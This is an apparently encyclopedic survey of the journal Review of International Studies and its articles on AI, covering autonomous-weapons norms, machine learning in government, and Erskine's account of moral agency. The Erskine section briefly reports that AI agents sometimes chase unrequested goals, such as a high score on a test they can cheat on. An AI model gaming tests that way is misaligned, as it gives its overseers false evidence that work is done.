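# Review of International Studies and its articles on artificial intelligence and world politics

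## The journal and its approach to world politics

*Review of International Studies* (RIS) is a peer-reviewed academic journal in International Relations (IR), the discipline that studies world politics. It belongs to the British International Studies Association (BISA), and Cambridge University Press publishes it. Most of its articles are not about artificial intelligence (AI). *RIS volume 51 issue 3 cover and back matter*, from May 2025, lists articles on Britain's scheme for housing Ukrainian refugees in private homes, anti-war voices in Azerbaijan and people's emotional attachment to the European Union, but none on AI. Since 2018, though, the journal has published a small number of articles on the subject. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss wrote about autonomous weapons, Louise Amoore about machine learning in government, Toni Erskine about moral responsibility and James Johnson about nuclear-armed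 rivals.

The journal first appeared in April 1975 as the *British Journal of International Studies*. Its homepage lists that title for 1975–1980, which implies that it became *Review of International Studies* in 1981. Its first editor, J. E. Spence, wanted it to "be genuinely eclectic" and to foster debate, according to *On the horizon* (2024), the introduction to the fiftieth-anniversary issue by Coward, Paterson and colleagues. By then, the journal had published 213 issues and more than 1,300 articles.

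Like many journals, Review of International Studies (RIS) says it is open to all kinds of research in its field. In the front matter of the anniversary issue, Review of International Studies (2024) undertakes to consider research "regardless of theoretical orientation or empirical focus", and BISA's *Call for special issue proposals* for 2027 is open to any theory or method. The review criteria are more restrictive. In its author instructions of February 2020, the journal asked reviewers whether a submission made a major contribution to existing debates in IR, and allowed authors up to 12,000 words. An article on AI therefore has to change how IR scholars think about something. The journal would probably reject an excellent technical account of a targeting system that left those debates unchanged, which partly explains why its AI articles spend so many pages on concepts.

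A team of eight editors began a four-year term in January 2024. Soumita Basu of South Asian University in India, Andrew Hom of the University of Edinburgh and Cian O'Driscoll of the Australian National University lead it, and their colleagues work in Britain, Denmark, Japan, Australia and the United States. This spread is deliberate, and the editors describe a mandate of "globalizing the journal as much as possible" in BISA's *Review of International Studies welcomes new editor team* (2024). Cambridge University Press' *Publishing ethics* gives the editors full control of the journal's intellectual direction and makes them answerable to BISA's trustees through an annual report. It also provides for double-anonymous review, in which authors and reviewers do not learn each other's names, and usually for at least two reviewers.

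The journal has published six issues a year since at least 2024. Review of International Studies' *About this journal* gives that figure, and Review of International Studies' *RIS volume 50 issue 6 Cover and Front matter* (2024) came out on 18 December of that year. BISA's page about RIS gives five issues a year, as does the printed front matter as late as May 2025.

The latest citation figures on the journal's own pages, in Cambridge University Press' *Journal metrics*, are a two-year impact factor of 3.2, a five-year impact factor of 3.6 and a CiteScore of 5.5. The two-year impact factor is the average number of citations in a year to articles from the previous two years, and CiteScore is a similar average over four years. Cambridge gives no year for these figures, but its list of past impact factors stops at 2021, so they are probably for 2022. BISA counts the rising impact factor as a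 sign of the journal's success, but the journal's ranking did not improve between 2011 and 2021. RIS ranked 17th of 81 IR journals in 2011 with an impact factor of 1.11, and 22nd of 96 in 2021 with 2.906. Citations rose across the whole field, and RIS ended the decade about where it had started, in the top quarter, after a dip to the middle of the table in 2012 and 2013. Cambridge warns readers against using any of these numbers to judge an individual article.

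RIS is a hybrid journal, so some articles are free to read and others require a subscription. Cambridge counted 29 open-access articles among the 49 published in 2022. According to the journal's *Why choose this journal?*, agreements between universities and the publisher cover open access for many authors. Under the 2020 instructions, others could pay a fee or post the accepted, uncopyedited manuscript on a personal website or in a university repository. BISA chose full open access for its other journal, the *European Journal of International Security*.

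### Four ways to ask about an AI weapon

Machine learning is a way of building software by fitting a model to data instead of writing its rules by hand. An autonomous weapons system is a weapon that can select and attack targets without further human action once it is activated. Some autonomous weapons use no machine learning. For example, a ship's gun that fires at anything approaching above a certain speed needs only a radar and a few fixed rules. Others could use it, such as a drone with an onboard machine-learning model that finds and strikes vehicles by itself. IR scholars from four families of theory would each want to know something different about such a drone.

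Realists explain what states do by power and insecurity. No government stands above states, so each has to protect itself, and whatever one buys for its defence tends to alarm its neighbours. A realist studying drones asks whether a state can safely choose not to build them when its rival has them. Coward and colleagues describe realists who once looked for law-like regularities that would let them predict world politics, and who then failed to foresee the end of the Cold War.

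Constructivists explain behaviour by shared ideas, identities and norms. A norm is a shared standard of appropriate behaviour, which may or may not be law. A constructivist would ask how much human control over the drone soldiers and diplomats will come to regard as normal, and how they will come to that view. Alexander Wendt put the constructivist thesis into the title of a famous 1992 article, "Anarchy is what states make of it". For example, the number of warheads cannot explain why North Korea's nuclear weapons frighten Washington and Britain's do not, because Britain has more of them.

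Critical scholars ask how a category or technology that everybody accepts came to be, and whom it serves. Coward and colleagues ask this about their own discipline, IR. Its familiar origin story is that it began in 1919 with a university chair at Aberystwyth in Wales, and they point out that European white men, often in imperial powers, told most such stories. A critical scholar studying the drone examines the training data, because somebody decided which vehicles count as suspicious and the people who drive them had no say in the decision.

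Normative theory concerns what actors in world politics ought to do and who can be blamed when they fail. Much of it relies on the idea of a moral agent, an actor that can have duties and be blamed for failing to meet them. Adult humans qualify, and many theorists think that states and armies do too. If a drone destroys an ambulance, a normative theorist asks whether the commander, the state or the manufacturer is to blame, and whether it makes sense to assign any blame to the drone itself.

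Only some of these families compete with one another. Realists and constructivists often do, because they explain the same behaviour differently and events can support one side or the other. If every major power bought such drones despite a strong and widely shared norm against them, constructivists would have to explain why. Arguments about who deserves blame are harder to test this way, because somebody may be responsible for a war even if nobody accepts responsibility. Individual articles also mix the families freely. Bode and Huelss, for instance, study norms, a constructivist subject, with a critical scholar's suspicion of what passes for normal.

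### The anniversary issue of 2024

The journal marked its fiftieth volume in May 2024 with a special issue, "Global Politics: The Next Fifty Years", which contains an introduction and ten articles. Coward and the rest of the outgoing editorial team guest-edited it. They chose to look forward partly because, they argue, histories of IR have tended to make the present look like the natural outcome of the past, and so to justify it.

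Coward and colleagues sort the articles under four themes: how to think about the future, the legacy of empire and race, technological change, and ecological crises, above all climate change. On the first theme, for example, Oliver Kessler and Halvard Leira argue that scholars should study how their concepts have changed and expect them to change again. On the second, contributors trace the legacy of empire and race in migration and economic crisis.

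Looking back at what people said about the attacks of 11 September 2001, the editors also warn in the introduction that "we should be very cautious about framing the future as a distinct break". One reason is that such claims have often aged badly. Another is that a forecast singles out some features of the present as lasting and gives people grounds to act now. If the public accepts that the coming danger is the lone extremist, a government can present facial recognition as a necessity. By the same reasoning, someone who announces a new age of AI warfare may also be making the case for a purchase.

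This is a good argument about motives but a weaker one about truth, because a forecast can serve somebody's interests and still be correct. The introduction itself includes a counterexample, the theorists who wrongly expected the Cold War's division into two blocs to last. Their mistake was to underrate change, so fear of overclaiming would not have helped them.

AI has a modest place in the issue. Coward and colleagues compare digital technology to the cotton machinery that shaped nineteenth-century politics and the oil that shaped twentieth-century politics. Within the technology theme, AI gets the most sustained attention in Erskine's article on moral agency and Mark Lacy's on the future of warfare. Kessler and Leira use it as one example among several of why the future is hard to think about. AI therefore figures in three of the ten articles, while climate change, by the editors' account,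 figures in seven. The comparison with cotton and oil also does not fit easily with Erskine's article. In that comparison, AI is something that states and companies use to gain power over one another, whereas Erskine asks whether a machine could ever be an actor in its own right, a question that does not arise for oil. The journal has since continued to publish on AI, including an article by Jakob Landwehr-Matlé, Kai Oppermann and Daniel Lambach, featured by BISA, on the stories that the United States, China and the European Union tell about AI.

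### AI in the journal's own work

When the present editors took over, they named the use of AI in research among the rapid changes they expected during their term. The journal's rules come mostly from its publisher, Cambridge University Press, whose research publishing ethics guidelines bind authors, reviewers and the editorial office. Cambridge's standard wording on AI appears in *Preparing your materials*, the author instructions of another of its journals. Under that wording, an AI tool cannot be an author because it cannot meet the accountability requirements of authorship, and any AI-generated content must follow the ordinary rules on plagiarism and citation.

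Cambridge University Press also requires authors to declare and describe any use of AI to generate text or images, translate, or analyse data. They need not declare using it to check spelling, suggest a single word or do minor formatting, but they remain accountable for every use. RIS follows the same guidelines, so its authors presumably face much the same requirements. The journal's ethics page requires reviewers to declare competing interests, but it has no rule of its own on whether they may enter a confidential manuscript into a chatbot, leaving the matter to Cambridge's general guidelines.

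BISA's *Artificial intelligence (AI) guidance and information sharing policy*, written in July 2026, covers staff, trustees and people who write for the association's website or blogs. It expressly excludes submissions to RIS. In some respects it is stricter than Cambridge's policy. Contributors who used AI must state why, for what and with which tool, and supply the prompts where possible. They may not put confidential or personal data into an AI system. Both documents exempt trivial uses in nearly identical terms, and both give the example of turning section headings bold.

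A month earlier, on 3 June 2026, RIS held a ninety-minute roundtable on generative AI at BISA's annual conference in Brighton. The programme entry, BISA's *AI and the academic research, writing, review, and editing process* (2026), describes a panel of journal and press editors who would discuss from experience how AI has affected writing, research and reviewing, and advise authors, reviewers and would-be editors on its "use (and abuse)". The organisers wrote that AI-led change often outpaces scholars' capacity to vet it or reflect on what it means for academia. At least regarding the editors' own work, this is a noticeably less calm way to talk about AI than in the anniversary issue, which had urged caution about announcing new ages two years earlier.

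## How autonomous weapons change the rules on using force

In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations*, Bode and Huelss (2018) argue that armies can change what counts as acceptable force simply by building, testing and using autonomous weapons, before diplomats have agreed to the change. Most writers on these weapons take the rules of war as given and ask whether the weapons can comply with them, for example whether a machine can tell a civilian from a soldier and who is responsible for its mistakes.

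### Where norms come from

Bode and Huelss argue against the usual constructivist account of how norms arise. In the late 1990s, constructivists argued that campaigners persuade a critical mass of states to adopt a new standard, and other states follow. Constructivists of the mid-2000s found this too orderly and stressed that states keep arguing about what a norm means. Both groups assumed that norms emerge from open debate and then govern behaviour. Nina Tannenwald's work on how using nuclear weapons became taboo is a prominent example.

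Bode and Huelss make two criticisms of this account. They first argue that scholars who look for norms only in debates will miss the ones that grow out of practices, the routine ways people do things. States comprehensively regulated chemical and nuclear weapons only after armies had used them in the world wars. Scholars studied the debates that followed, but paid much less attention to how using the weapons had come to seem appropriate.

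Their second criticism is that constructivists study too narrow a range of norms. Fundamental norms, such as respect for human rights, are about what is morally right, and the public and the courts judge governments by them. Procedural norms are about what works in an organisation. In an army, they include efficiency, obeying orders and defeating the enemy.

Bode and Huelss adapt this distinction from Antje Wiener, who ranked norms in a hierarchy. Standard procedures rank lowest in her scheme. They put fundamental norms into effect and attract little moral argument. Bode and Huelss think this lack of argument may make procedures more powerful, because nobody scrutinizes them. They also think a procedure can determine what a fundamental norm means. For example, the principle that humans must control the use of force has little practical meaning for a gunner until somebody decides how many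 seconds the gunner has to react.

### A sentry gun on the Korean border

South Korea developed the SGR-A1, a stationary sentry gun, in the 2000s and has used it at the Demilitarized Zone with North Korea. The gun has heat and motion sensors and an automatic firing system, so in theory it can detect, select and shoot a person without human help. Bode and Huelss mention it only briefly, as a weapon with several modes of operation, and say it is unclear how easily its operators could switch it to autonomous mode. The history of such a gun below is therefore hypothetical, built from the steps in their argument.

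At first the human is "in the loop". Sensors pick up a moving figure, and a soldier in a control room looks at the image and decides whether to fire. Armies operate remote-controlled drones this way. Bode and Huelss list the drawbacks of this arrangement: the soldier may have more information than one person can absorb, the signal has to travel to the control room and back, and an enemy can interfere with the link.

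When an army moves a soldier "on the loop", the soldier is still formally in charge, but the gun picks its own targets and fires unless the soldier stops it. The roboticist Noel Sharkey has proposed five levels of human control. They range from a person deliberating about each target to a program selecting targets and giving a person limited time to veto them. If the soldier has four seconds to veto a shot and it is dark, the soldier will probably let most of the shots go ahead.

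A procedural norm can form at this point. The army trains recruits to work within the four seconds, tests new guns against that figure and writes its manuals around it. An officer who insists on examining every image now seems slow and falls behind in exercises. Bode and Huelss expect other armies to follow for fear of falling behind, and quote a complaint from Britain's Ministry of Defence that its thinking "lags behind the art of the currently possible".

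In the last step, the standard spreads from the army to the public. People begin to defend the gun as morally right as well as useful, because it keeps their own soldiers out of danger or because a machine feels no hatred and might kill fewer bystanders. Taking the soldier "out of the loop" altogether then looks like a small adjustment to a gun that everybody already trusts. No one has had to debate whether machines may kill people, and diplomats who later want to ban the practice will find that armies already regard it as normal.

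The Israeli HAROP is a more aggressive weapon, a loitering munition. This is a drone that flies over an area looking for a target and destroys itself in the attack. Its manufacturer, Israel Aerospace Industries, advertises it as an autonomous platform that finds, identifies and attacks targets. Azerbaijan reportedly used one in a deadly attack on a bus during the Nagorno-Karabakh fighting of April 2016. Bode and Huelss do not establish whether a person or the munition selected the bus, though their argument depends on that difference.

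### Habit or norm?

All this is plausible, but Bode and Huelss illustrate their argument rather than test it. They acknowledge this, describing the article as the outline of a research programme. Much of their evidence about particular weapons comes from manufacturers, military press releases and news reports. For instance, they cite a Pentagon announcement that 103 small drones had shown "collective decision-making" in a test, which is little evidence of what officers considered appropriate before and after the test. Better evidence that a norm had changed would be something like training manuals from different years or interviews with operators about what their colleagues expect of them, but the article has neither.

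Their best evidence concerns ordinary drones, which humans control remotely. American drone strikes became routine while their legality was still disputed, and in a 2013 poll 75 per cent of American voters approved of strikes on people and other targets deemed a threat to the United States. So a contested way of killing can become normal without a treaty. But those voters approved of strikes ordered by humans, which doesn't show that they would accept a machine's choice of target.

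Bode and Huelss also concede that some procedural norms work against autonomous weapons. Control is central to how armies work, and the American military has cancelled several autonomous programmes after spending a lot of money on them. They recall Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 judged a warning of incoming missiles to be a false alarm and did not report it. They argue that a machine working within fixed parameters would not have felt that something was wrong.

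They expect military culture's pull towards autonomy to outweigh its pull against it, mostly because of competition. Once one army gains an advantage from these weapons, others will feel pressure to copy it. This is probably true, but a realist could have made the same argument without mentioning norms.

A more basic objection is that practice may show only habit. Soldiers may go along with a machine because it is convenient, without believing that they should. People criticise those who break a norm, and those who break it tend to make excuses, but an observer who sees only repeated behaviour cannot tell a norm from a habit. Bode and Huelss accept that the practices fall far short of customary international law, which requires states to believe that the law demands or permits what they do. They reply that a practice still creates a status quo that is hard to challenge. In the European Research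 Council's *How AI is reshaping the rules of war*, Bode adds that a norm can emerge, and influence how militaries design and use technology, without everybody sharing it. This answers the complaint that there is no consensus, but it leaves the more basic objection unanswered because it does not explain how to distinguish a norm from a habit.

### The book and the work that followed

Bode and Huelss expanded the argument in their book *Autonomous Weapons Systems and International Norms* (2022), which distinguishes between legal and normative international orders. A legal order consists of rules, while a normative order also includes regular practices and the understandings of appropriate behaviour that come with them, whether or not anyone has written them down. Armed drones are again the main precedent. Bode and Huelss argue that states justified drone strikes during the 2010s with competing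 readings of the law on when they may use force, and that governments now agree less about what that law means than they did ten years earlier.

The book also added air defence, a case with a much longer record than the sentry gun's. Warships and missile batteries have had automated and autonomous features for decades, because an incoming missile leaves a human little time to react. Bode and Huelss argue that the use of these systems has already set standards for how much human control counts as enough. In March 2003, during the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado jet that its computer had classified as a missile, killing both crew members. The operators could have held their fire, but they had about a minute to decide, and British investigators found that Patriot crews were trained to react quickly and trust the system. That practice comes close to a procedural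 norm in Bode and Huelss's sense. It is less clear that a standard for shooting at missiles carries over to shooting at people.

The book's historical chapter also offers good evidence for the other side. States regulated submarines, chemical weapons and nuclear weapons after armies had used them, but they banned blinding lasers before the weapons were fully operational. Debate can therefore come before use, and in 2016 China named the laser ban as a model for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Bode and Huelss would answer that autonomy is harder to define. A blinding laser is a particular device with a particular effect, whereas many existing weapons, as they put it in the article, are arguably only a software update away from greater autonomy.

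Some of the research they called for has since taken place. Bode has studied how China, Japan, Russia and the United States design, test and use weapons with AI. The European Research Council funded AutoNorms, a project on the subject, and a successor project led to the *AutoPractices toolkit* (2026), which the Center for War Studies in Denmark published with the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). RIS published another article on targeting, *Choking engine of war* (2023), which reconsiders the part human agency plays in it.

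### What "meaningful human control" means

Campaigners and diplomats have increasingly based their case on "meaningful human control". The phrase lets them discuss the human's role without defining an autonomous weapon, a definition they have never agreed on. But it can mean very different things, as national policies suggest, and Bode and Huelss expect practice to determine its meaning.

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012, was the first national policy on autonomous weapons. It requires designers to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment" about using force. Human Rights Watch welcomed it as the world's first moratorium on fully autonomous weapons, partly because it had a ten-year expiry date. Mark Gubrud, a critic of the policy, pointed out that such dates are routine and that officials could waive the directive's restrictions. The directive also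 separates autonomous weapons from "semi-autonomous" ones, which attack targets or groups of targets that a human has selected. But it barely defines selection, so there is little difference between the two. Britain instead defined an autonomous system as one that understands "higher-level intent", which excludes the weapons likely to appear soon.

The Pentagon reissued the directive in 2023 and kept the phrase about appropriate levels of judgment. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) quotes an American definition nearly the same as the 2012 version, except that "human operator" has become "operator". The hardware has changed more than the definition. In July 2026 the US Marine Corps selected Bullfrog, a system that detects and tracks drones and automatically aims a gun at them. A system can aim a gun without deciding to fire it, so the selection alone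 does not show that the Marines have removed humans from that decision.

Control may weaken even where a human approves every strike. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) discusses software that recommends targets, including in the war between Israel and Hamas, and concludes that such systems "only nominally preserve human control". Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that the standard of civilian protection "drifts downward" as states accept less human judgment, which is very close to the thesis of Bode and Huelss's 2018 article. Both describe the danger without measuring it.

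According to *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025), opponents of autonomous weapons misunderstand what the law on distinguishing civilians from combatants requires. If so, some of what looks like a falling standard may be armies doing what the law already allowed. Bode and Huelss can partly defend their argument, because they never claimed that law and norms are the same. Bode makes the same distinction between legal and social norms in *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI* (2025), a note on human control for HCSS, a research centre in The Hague. But if the older standard was a social norm and not a legal one, someone has to show that people actually held it.

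### The talks in Geneva

Bode and Huelss predicted that practice would outpace treaty-making. States have discussed autonomous weapons since 2013 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In December 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts, which could discuss the subject but not negotiate a treaty. When the group first met in November 2017, 22 states wanted a pre-emptive ban, and none of the main developers was among them. By January 2021, 30 states supported a ban, including China, which wanted to ban only the use of the weapons.

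In November 2026 the convention's members met in Geneva for a review conference. Halfway through, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted support for binding rules in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 22, because a binding instrument could permit some autonomous weapons and restrict others. A closer comparison is with September 2020, when more than 65 states had endorsed group statements calling for a binding instrument. Support has clearly grown since then, but by less than a rise from 22 to 98.

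The conference ended on 21 November without a commitment to binding rules. Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations, but the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to the Associated Press report *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (ABC News, 2026). The convention works by consensus, so any one of its 128 parties can block a decision. The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding rules, and Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker outcome partly to Russia, whose procedural objections forced the cancellation of some formal meetings. Three days before the conference ended, the International Committee of the Red Cross had urged states in *Autonomous weapons* (2026) to act at once to preserve meaningful human control. Some observers now want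 to move the talks to a forum where one state cannot stop them, and SIPRI has described growing dissatisfaction with the convention.

The prediction about treaties was right, but it was also fairly safe. Anyone who knew that the convention needed consensus and that the states building the weapons did not want binding rules could have made it without a theory of norms.

The more distinctive prediction is that using autonomous weapons would change what people consider acceptable, and the evidence for this is mixed. According to GIGA (2026), a German research institute, autonomous weapons already operate in Ukraine, Gaza and Sudan. Activists quoted by the Associated Press were more cautious, describing select instances but no widespread rollout yet. More governments have also asked for binding rules, which would be odd if autonomous killing were coming to seem normal. Bode and Huelss could reply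 that what matters is the practice of the few states with the weapons, and that those states are the ones resisting rules. That is a fair answer, but a standard shared by a handful of armies, against the declared wishes of about a hundred governments, is much less than a new norm of international relations.

A treaty in 2028 would not refute the thesis that practice will shape what counts as appropriate whether or not states impose a ban. This makes the thesis hard to test, but it is also the most useful part for a negotiator. If a treaty required "meaningful human control" without defining it, armies would decide what the words meant, and giving an operator four seconds to veto a strike might well qualify.

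## How machine learning affects government and moral responsibility

Bode and Huelss examine how AI affects the rules on using force, while two other RIS articles cover its effects on the people and states that use it. Louise Amoore, a political geographer at Durham University, argues that governments begin to see politics differently when they rely on machine learning. Toni Erskine, a professor of international politics at the Australian National University, worries that soldiers and leaders will stop feeling responsible for decisions that are still theirs.

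### Features, clusters and attributes

Amoore's *Machine learning political orders* (published online in 2022 and in print in 2023) starts from the shift from hand-written rules to machine learning. One of her examples of the older approach is a lender's program that labels an applicant high-risk if income is below one figure and savings are below another. In deep learning, the kind of machine learning that uses neural networks with many layers, the program instead adjusts itself to past examples until its outputs are close to the desired ones.

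Suppose a city council wants to know which of its tenants will fall behind on rent. It trains a model on several years of records, and the model learns that tenants are more likely to fall behind when their rent starts arriving a week late and they have recently changed banks and phoned the council twice. This pattern is called a feature, and nobody at the council chose it in advance. A feature in a real neural network might have no plain description.

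Suppose a model groups tenants with similar features into a cluster of 200 people, 60 of whom later fell behind on rent. If the council treats all 200 as unreliable payers, including the 140 who paid, unreliability has become an attribute. Amoore likes the word "attribute" because it covers both a property of the data and something people attribute to one another. In this example, the model found the cluster, but the council chose the label for its members.

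Amoore argues more broadly that states come to see political problems as problems a model can solve. Training works backwards from a target by adjusting the weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each signal counts. She thinks governments begin to work the same way. Officials set a limit on immigration and ask which way of processing the data will meet it, instead of arguing about what a border is for. They then stop debating aims that the target leaves out. Failure also troubles them less, because they treat a bad result as more data for the next adjustment.

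### What would count against Amoore

The easiest of Amoore's cases to test is an algorithm that the British Home Office used to sort visa applications into high, medium and low risk. In 2020 the Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants and the legal group Foxglove challenged it, arguing that one of its inputs, nationality, was a proxy for race. The Home Office agreed to remove nationality. Amoore thinks this achieved little, because a model can produce much the same groups from travel history, family ties or time spent abroad.

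Somebody with access to the tool could check this by running the same applications through it with and without nationality, and comparing how many people from each country it flags. If the gap between countries nearly disappeared without nationality, Amoore would be wrong about this tool. Her example would also fail if officials had written the risk rules by hand, because the tool would then be the older kind of software. She treats it as machine learning without describing how it worked.

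The broader claim is harder to test. Minutes showing that ministers argued about the purpose of visas as much after the tool arrived as before would count against it, as would a government dropping a model because voters hated the results. But Amoore writes that even when a court rules against a trial or a department removes an input, "still nothing revolutionary can emerge". If campaigners' victories confirm the theory as well as their defeats do, it is hard to see what evidence could refute it.

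Politicians also started from targets before they had deep learning. In 2010, for example, Britain's Conservatives promised to cut net migration to the tens of thousands. Amoore says at one point that the new algorithms and the decline of the post-war, rules-based order are only correlated. Elsewhere in the article she calls the move to deep learning "a condition of possibility" for that decline, which is a much stronger claim, and she doesn't demonstrate it.

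More recent European systems fit her account only in part. The EU's travel authorisation scheme, due to start in the last quarter of 2026, will screen travellers with both rule-based and algorithmic procedures, according to *Algorithmic Migration*, from the German research institute SWP, so written rules have evidently survived. The EU's asylum agency does use machine learning to forecast asylum applications so that governments can prepare, according to the think tank EUROPEUM. A government could use such a forecast to open more reception centres or to build more fences, and that choice is still political.

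Amoore has since turned to generative AI. An image classifier learns how likely a label is, given an image, whereas a generative model estimates the whole distribution its training data came from and draws new examples from that estimate. In *A world model* (*Political Geography*, 2024), Amoore, Campolo and colleagues discuss a demonstration by the software company Palantir. In it, an operator watching Eastern Europe asks a language model for three ways to target enemy equipment, and the model lists an air strike, long-range artillery and a tactical team.

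Amoore and colleagues ask what data a model would need before it suggested de-escalating or rechecking the evidence. This is a good question, but the demonstration doesn't answer it, because the operator asked for ways to attack and the model gave three. To show that the model itself had narrowed the choice, someone would have to ask it an open question and see whether it still proposed only attacks.

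### Who can bear a duty

In *AI and the future of IR*, written for the journal's anniversary issue, Erskine (2024) asks what sort of thing can be blamed. The answer affects who is to blame if, for example, the operator picks the artillery and it hits a school.

For Erskine, a moral agent can deliberate, understand the probable consequences of its actions, evaluate its reasons and act on its conclusions. A moral agent need not be good. A war criminal is a moral agent, which is why people can blame him, but a toddler is not. To be blamed in a particular case, an agent must also have been able and free to do the right thing. A soldier who shoots a civilian because someone is holding a gun to her own head may have an excuse. Erskine's threshold is modest. Following the philosopher Onora O'Neill, she points out that ordinary adults pass it with limited rationality and understanding.

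Organisations can pass it too. In Erskine's account, one qualifies if it has:

- an identity that is more than the sum of its members' identities;
- a decision-making structure that can commit it to a policy some or all members did not favour, and that lets it reflect on its reasons;
- ways of turning its decisions into action;
- an identity that lasts over time;
- a conception of itself as a unit.

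A cabinet split between sanctions and invasion might settle on a blockade that no minister wanted at first, and the blockade would still be the state's decision. Most states, and many companies and charities, can make decisions as a body and so can be blamed for what they do. The G20 and "coalitions of the willing" cannot make decisions as a body, so the blame for what they do belongs to their members.

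Whether a state or a machine can be a moral agent depends largely on whether moral agency requires consciousness. Alexander Wendt, who has defended the idea that states are people, worried that a state without a collective consciousness would be only an impoverished kind of person. Erskine thinks moral agency requires neither consciousness nor emotion. Anyone who thinks only a conscious being can deserve blame will reject her view of states and find it much harder to accept a machine as a moral agent.

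Because Erskine counts states as moral agents, she cannot exclude machines merely for being unlike humans. She excludes them because they lack what she calls reflexive autonomy. The Phalanx, which defends warships against missiles, can search for a target, track it, engage it and assess whether it has destroyed it without human help, but this autonomy is merely reactive. A machine with reflexive autonomy could evaluate and revise the code that guides it, genuinely choose to do otherwise, and act for reasons of its own. Erskine says that no existing machine qualifies, and takes no position on whether anyone will ever build one that does.

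### Would the AI agents of 2026 pass?

Erskine was writing about sentry guns and ChatGPT, but the AI agents of 2026 are a harder case. They write and revise large programs, often finish tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and abandon plans that don't work. Unlike the Phalanx, they do more than react. They can already meet part of her test, read literally, because an agent can edit the software that runs it, and agents now write most of the code at the leading AI companies.

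But a language model's behaviour depends mainly on its weights, which its developer set in training, and an agent that rewrites a payroll program does not change them. Erskine's test also concerns ends, not just means. An agent told to make the program faster may reject three methods and invent a fourth, but to pass the test it would also have to be able to ask whether the job was worth doing, and to refuse or change it for its own reasons. Models do refuse some requests, but Erskine would presumably reply that their developers trained them to, so the reasons are still the developers'.

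That reply is weaker than it looks, because people also get their values from others, usually parents and teachers. Erskine says that an autonomous agent acts on factors that are its own, "authentic in some sense", but never specifies which sense. A program that edits itself might count as autonomous on a loose reading, while many humans would not on a strict one.

Erskine sets a lower standard for institutions than for language models. She requires only that a state's procedures produce "something analogous to intentions". Erskine and Miller (2026) write in *Computer says, “war”?* that language models may appear to deliberate, exercise judgment and reflect on themselves, but can do none of these things. Their main reason is that a model works by predicting the next symbol. Erskine does not raise a similar objection to ministries, which work by passing memos around.

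Her verdict probably still stands, because the people who train and instruct today's agents give them their goals. Agents do sometimes pursue things nobody asked for, such as a high score on a test they can cheat on, but a flaw left by training is not a considered choice. Still, defending the verdict requires finding out where a model's goals come from and whether it can revise them, not just describing how it produces text.

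### Duties to machines

A moral patient is a being to which others owe duties for its own sake. A baby is a moral patient before it is a moral agent. Erskine thinks a state is a moral agent but never a moral patient, because it cannot suffer, so dissolving a state may wrong its people but not the state itself. She puts machines in the same position. A machine that passed her test for moral agency would owe duties to people, but they would owe it nothing and could dismantle it for parts. Doing so would wrong only people who relied on the machine, such as an old man who lost his care robot.

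Kant would have disagreed, because he tied dignity to the capacity to govern oneself by reason, so a machine with real reflexive autonomy would deserve respect whether or not it felt anything. This is awkward for Erskine, who borrows so much from O'Neill, one of Kant's best-known interpreters. But the Kantian view also has a problem. If agency were enough to deserve respect, a state that met Erskine's five conditions would seem to have a right to exist for its own sake, which she rejects.

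Erskine assumes that machines have no consciousness and would feel no pain. Philosophers who work on AI welfare, including Robert Long and Jeff Sebo, think there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will soon be conscious. There is no agreed test for machine consciousness. If a machine could suffer, Erskine's own standard would make it a moral patient, so her conclusion depends on her assumption about consciousness.

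People are quick to sympathise with robots. Erskine retells the story of a mine-clearing robot, built like a stick insect, that lost a leg every time it blew up a mine. It was working as its engineer intended, but when it was dragging itself along on its last leg, the colonel in charge stopped the test and called it inhumane.

### Misplaced responsibility

If people credit a simple robot with pain, they may also believe that machines can bear blame. Erskine uses the term "misplaced responsibility" for expecting something to bear a duty that it cannot bear. She says this already happens when people treat their tools as moral agents. She also describes a hypothetical form, in which people build a real machine agent and expect it to share human morals.

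Her present-day example is the Super aEgis II, a South Korean gun turret tested in the Demilitarized Zone and exported to the United Arab Emirates and Qatar. Like the SGR-A1, it can in principle fire without human help, but its makers added a safeguard that requires an operator to enter a password to unlock the gun and then give the order to fire.

An operator on her two-hundredth night shift has seen the gun pick out many figures, nearly always correctly. When it picks out another, she may glance at the screen without looking for signs that this one is a farmer. This is automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer and stop looking for evidence against it. After a while she may feel that the gun decides and she only types. The engineer Mary Cummings calls this a "moral buffer" because it distances people from what they do. Or the operator may feel that she and the gun share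 the decision, so that only half the blame is hers. Erskine argues that the gun can't take any share of the responsibility, and that even among people who act together, sharing responsibility doesn't reduce anyone's part of it.

This argument is persuasive as philosophy, but it has little evidence behind it. Erskine relies on research about computer interfaces in general and has no study of people who operate this gun. Deferring to a machine is also different from feeling less responsible, since an anxious operator might accept every recommendation and still feel guilty. Johnson, in *Can AI behave ethically during military crises?*, also treats automation bias as a threat to human moral agency, but only an experiment that measured both deference and guilt could show that guilt falls as deference rises.

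Erskine proposes that designers make such systems hard to mistake for moral agents. She likes the turret's spoken warning, "Turn back, or we'll shoot!", because "we" reminds the operator that she is involved. But "we" could just as easily make the gun sound like a colleague, which would encourage the mistake Erskine wants to prevent. Her other suggestion, "Stop or my human counterpart will decide to shoot!", is clearer, though she admits it is unwieldy.

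Erskine also argues that operators with AI tools should expect more of themselves, in proportion to their greater capacities. This argument works if the tool helps them think. But if it gives an operator four seconds to decide and no explanation, it has reduced the operator's capacity to deliberate, and by Erskine's principle more of the responsibility should move to the people who designed and bought the gun.

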